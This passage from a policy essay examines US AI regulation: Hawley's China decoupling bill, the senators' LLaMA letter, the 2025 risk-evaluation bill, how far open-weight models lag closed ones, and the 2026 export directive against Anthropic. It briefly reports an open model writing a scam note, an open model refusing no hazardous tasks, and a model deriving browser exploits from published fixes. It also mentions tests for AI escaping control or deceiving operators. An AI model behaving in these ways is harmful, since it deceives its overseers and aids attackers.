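Blumenthal himself made a similar argument. He said there was "a moral imperative here," and that the country loses its way when it loses its moral compass. His examples were the use of American computing power to subjugate Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and to identify dissidents in Iran by facial recognition. Hartzog agreed that the United States should not try to win a race to violate human rights.

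This reply doesn't show that controls work. If the Chinese police can buy equivalent equipment elsewhere, an American refusal to sell may not protect any Uyghurs. But the objection assumes that a rule is worth having only if it reduces total harm, which many people reject. Most would think it wrong to sell a weapon to a man who has announced a murder, even if the shop next door would sell him one. The same reasoning applies to an American company that releases an unsafe product at home, because worse foreign products don't excuse it. The moral argument is less useful for deciding how much to spend on a license or how much delay to accept, because those questions depend on how much harm the license prevents.

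### Hawley and China

Hawley's answer to foreign competition was separation from China. His opening statement in May, transcribed by Hendrix, already mentioned AI in China and other adversary countries. That day he preferred lawsuits to an agency, although he acknowledged that a new agency might avoid regulatory capture.

In September Hawley pressed Smith to close Microsoft's research centers in China. He asked about MS-Celeb, a database of 10 million faces that Microsoft had released in 2016, and said China had used it to train facial recognition software. Smith said he was not familiar with that. He said China led the field because its 1.4 billion people produced so much data. When Smith said China supplied only 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue, Hawley answered that the company could afford to leave. Smith argued that American companies operating in China were safer keeping their data with Microsoft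 than with a Chinese firm. Hawley replied that he wanted General Motors to build its cars in the United States.

If Smith was right about the data, Microsoft's departure would hardly have slowed Chinese facial recognition. Hawley's demand would then rest mainly on the moral argument. He called the Chinese government "fundamentally evil" and was less willing than Blumenthal to accept cooperation with an adversary.

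On January 29, 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Hawley introduced a bill to separate American AI development from China's. According to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), the bill would ban trade in AI technology with China, AI research by American companies in China or with Chinese companies, and investment in Chinese AI. Hawley said that every dollar and "gig of data" that went into Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States.

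The trade provisions are very broad. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would prohibit imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, and exports of either to China, starting 180 days after enactment. "Technology" includes memory, hard drives and cloud services made to run AI. The bill defines AI to include any automated process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions," which would seem to cover a spreadsheet. Willful violators would face the criminal penalties in existing export-control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison.

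The import ban fills a gap in the 2023 framework by covering foreign AI that enters the United States. But it bans technology based on origin alone, so a Chinese model that passed every safety test would still be illegal to import. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could stifle innovation and weaken American technical dominance. The export ban would also test Dally's prediction about software, since Chinese programmers who lost access to Nvidia's tools would have more reason to improve Huawei's.

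The import ban would be hardest to enforce against models like DeepSeek's, whose weights anyone could download. If courts treated a download as an import, the government could threaten American websites and cloud companies that distributed the weights. Finding copies on private computers would require something close to the surveillance that Ossoff had called inconceivable.

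## Downloadable models and the 2025 evaluation bill

Blumenthal and Hawley had run into the problem of downloadable weights before they announced their framework. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA, a language model whose largest version had 65 billion weights. Within days someone posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could copy it. At two bytes per weight, the model took up about 130 gigabytes, small enough to fit on the USB drive that Dally later described.

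### The LLaMA letter

On June 6, 2023, the senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2023). They granted that open models let more people find and fix flaws, and that keeping AI inside a few companies could entrench them. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it in response to abuse. Open-source models like LLaMA, they wrote, "will always be available to bad actors" once they are public.

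In one of their examples, ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA complied. This shows that Meta had added few safeguards, but it is weak evidence of a new danger because most swindlers can write such a note themselves.

The senators asked Meta nine questions and requested answers by June 15. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, whether it had considered giving them access through its own servers, and whether it had any rule for deciding that a model was too capable to release. They did not ask Meta to withdraw LLaMA, which would have been pointless by then, or propose a license for publishing weights.

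Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI. Meta kept to its approach, and VentureBeat soon reported that the company was working on a version of LLaMA for commercial use. Llama 2 came out in July. Blumenthal acknowledged that it had more documentation of safety work than the original LLaMA, but he suspected that business decisions were driving Meta's agenda.

### The July hearing

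He made that remark at the subcommittee's July 25 hearing. The witnesses were Bengio, UC Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. According to Hendrix's transcript, Bengio said published weights help people who could never build a model themselves, because training a large model might cost $100 million but adapting one to act as an internet troll costs very little. When Blumenthal asked for solutions, Bengio suggested that companies "avoid releasing more of these pre-trained large models." He thought governments could act on this because very few companies could train such models.

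That was reasonable in 2023, but it depended on those few companies answering to governments willing to stop them. Russell told the same hearing that Americans had slightly overstated the threat from China and that its companies had mostly built inferior copies. By late 2026 the strongest open models came from Chinese companies, and an American rule against publishing weights would have been hard to enforce against them.

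Amodei thought the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited" and saw room for small and medium-sized ones, but he worried about the large models he expected within two or three years. He repeated the letter's point that a company can respond to abuse only while it controls the model. He wanted advocates of open release to show that they could build safeguards users couldn't easily remove. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from limits on free competitors, but his technical point was correct and the problem remains. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported on a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hazardous hacking or biology tasks.

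Russell compared publishing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets. He said a warning label would not free the seller from liability. He also suggested redesigning computers so that they ran only software they could prove was safe. Unlike a rule about releases, this might stop people from running copies they already had. But nobody knows how to prove that a large language model is safe, and many older computers would still run any software.

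Hawley's main fear that day was that one, two or three corporations would control AI. This makes open weights a difficult issue for him, because a rule that stopped Meta from publishing its models would protect Google and OpenAI from a free competitor. He came close to admitting this in the letter he had signed.

### A bill to test the largest models

On September 29, 2025, Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, with Blumenthal as co-sponsor. The bill would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

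The threshold is about five times the common estimate for GPT-4. LLaMA was far smaller. Engineers estimate training computation as six operations per weight for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training text. Meta trained the largest LLaMA on about 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³

That is less than one 180th of the threshold, so the bill would not have covered the model that prompted the senators' letter.

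Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to set up a testing program that included some classified tests. Red teams, experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would try to get around its safeguards using methods at least as good as those of real attackers. The department would estimate how likely a system was to escape human control, deceive its operators, endanger critical infrastructure or help an adversary make weapons. The bill also lists significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and labor markets as a risk, which would be much harder to test for in a laboratory.

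Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and details of how they built the system. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

This is weaker than a license that depends on test results. The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks, but the bill sets no standard the model must meet. A company that joined the program, handed over its files and received a very unfavorable report could apparently still release the model. However, the bill also sets no deadline for the tests, so the department could delay a release for months by arguing that a company has not "participated" until testing is over. A court might then have to decide whether the department was right.

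The bill could still lead to a license. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan recommending licensing requirements and certification procedures based on the test results. The plan would also outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The senators' 2023 proposal called for a license without saying what a model must achieve to get one. Their 2025 bill would collect the evidence first, which is more sensible but slower.

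The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day Hawley introduced it. In mid-2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed the referral as the latest action. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Published weights and foreign developers

The bill defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system or otherwise giving people access to a system outside the developer's custody. Meta's limited release of LLaMA to researchers would therefore have counted if the model had been large enough. The requirement applies at the right moment, before any copies leave the company.

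A court might object to the requirement on free-speech grounds. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections.

The bill covers any person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and nothing in it limits this to American developers. It therefore seems that Moonshot AI would have to join the program before selling Americans access to a Kimi model that had crossed the threshold. It is less clear whether the company would have to join if it posted the weights on a Chinese website and Americans downloaded them for free. The fine would also do little to deter a company with no American assets. Chinese developers could reach the threshold without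 American chips, because Huawei's Horinger site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days at the rate assumed in the GPT-4 calculation.

The words "owns" and "substantially modifies" may be more useful. An American company that retrained a large Chinese model and sold access to it would become a developer, and the government could fine it. This would cover some of the American companies that Marcus's staged release would have to cover. However, the company could not supply the original training data, and the bill doesn't explain what would happen if the department asked for it. Someone who ran the model privately would not count as deploying it.

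### How far behind open models are

A domestic rule gains more time if open models take longer to match closed ones. Raschka (2026) measured this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

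On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so open models are said to be about three months behind. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights on November 4, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The other 29 days had passed since Kimi's release, and the measured lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

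The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. In an October 16 result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored highest among open models on Epoch's cybersecurity index, a level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That result predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the two figures describe different models at different times. Still, Epoch AI found in May that open models trailed by an average of four months on its general index, which suggests that they do take longer to catch up in cybersecurity.

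In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in its own tests that recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is narrower than the six to ten months seen through most of 2025.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test data was public, but eight to ten months where it was private. One possible reason is that developers tune their models for tests they can see. If so, a three-month gap on well-known benchmarks may understate how far open models trail on unfamiliar work.

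### How long a review can take

Suppose a company finishes a closed model that must be reviewed before release, and an equally capable open model comes out some months later without review. The closed model comes out first only if its review takes less time than that gap. If the gap is three months, a one-month review means the closed model comes out two months before the open one, while a five-month review means it comes out two months after.

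*L* starts when the closed model is ready, while the published gaps start at its public release. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 thirty days before releasing it (an invented figure), Kimi's 64-day gap would mean an *L* of 94 days. A 30-day review would then leave about two months before Kimi matched the model, and a 90-day review would leave four days.

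The calculation changes if the open developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger closed model, a practice called distillation. Some American officials alleged in 2026 that Chinese developers had distilled American models, and Tech Policy Press reported that the officials had suggested restrictions in retaliation. But nobody can collect answers from a model that is still under review, so the review also delays developers who want to distill it.

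A hypothetical open developer would need eight months to match the closed model alone, or three months from when it could start using the closed model's answers. It would take whichever route is faster.

| Length of review | Closed model's lead if the open developer works alone | Closed model's lead if the open developer can also distill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 3 months |
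| 6 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 9 months | 1 month behind | 1 month behind |

With distillation, the lead stays at three months unless the review takes longer than five. In this example, a four-month review wouldn't let the open model come out first, even though the review is longer than the three-month gap. Working out how long a real review could take before it gave away the lead therefore requires knowing how much open developers depend on distillation, as well as the size of the gap. A small early release of the kind Marcus would allow could let the copying begin before the full review.

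A lead is useful only if someone uses it. During a review, the developer can give the model to companies that maintain important software, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good open model. These companies could have up to the full *L* months to do this, even though the public has to wait *r* of those months for access. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

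Publishing a software fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser to work out attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Software makers would need to keep a fix private until people can install it, which is difficult for a project that does its work in public. A hospital that updates its computers once a year would gain little from a six-month lead. Biological threats are harder still to defend against, since six months is a short time to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone.

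### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026 the government controlled the release of American models even though Congress had not passed the senators' bill. On June 2, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Just Security noted that the president could not lawfully have required licenses without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress. Ten days after Trump's order, the Commerce Department issued the export-control order against Anthropic that Marcus criticized.

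The order was a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented because it meant that giving people access to a model could require an export license. The rule applied to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer worldwide.

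The Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic restored the models the next day. Going by Raschka's figures, Fable 5 came out on June 9, so the shutdown began three days after its release and made it unavailable for 19 days of its lead over open competitors.

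The administration also pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve, PYMNTS reported. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

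Conner also calls the result a de facto licensing system. It lacks most of what the senators wanted in 2023, including an independent oversight body and rules against conflicts of interest. Because the framework is secret, the public can't tell how long a review might take.

The June directive worked because Anthropic was an American company that could switch its models off. The government has no such control over Moonshot or the copies of its models that people have already downloaded. It considered acting against Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table," according to Lawfare, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned against broad restrictions. By September, Washington had debated a ban and declined it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Moonshot did not need an American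 license to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.
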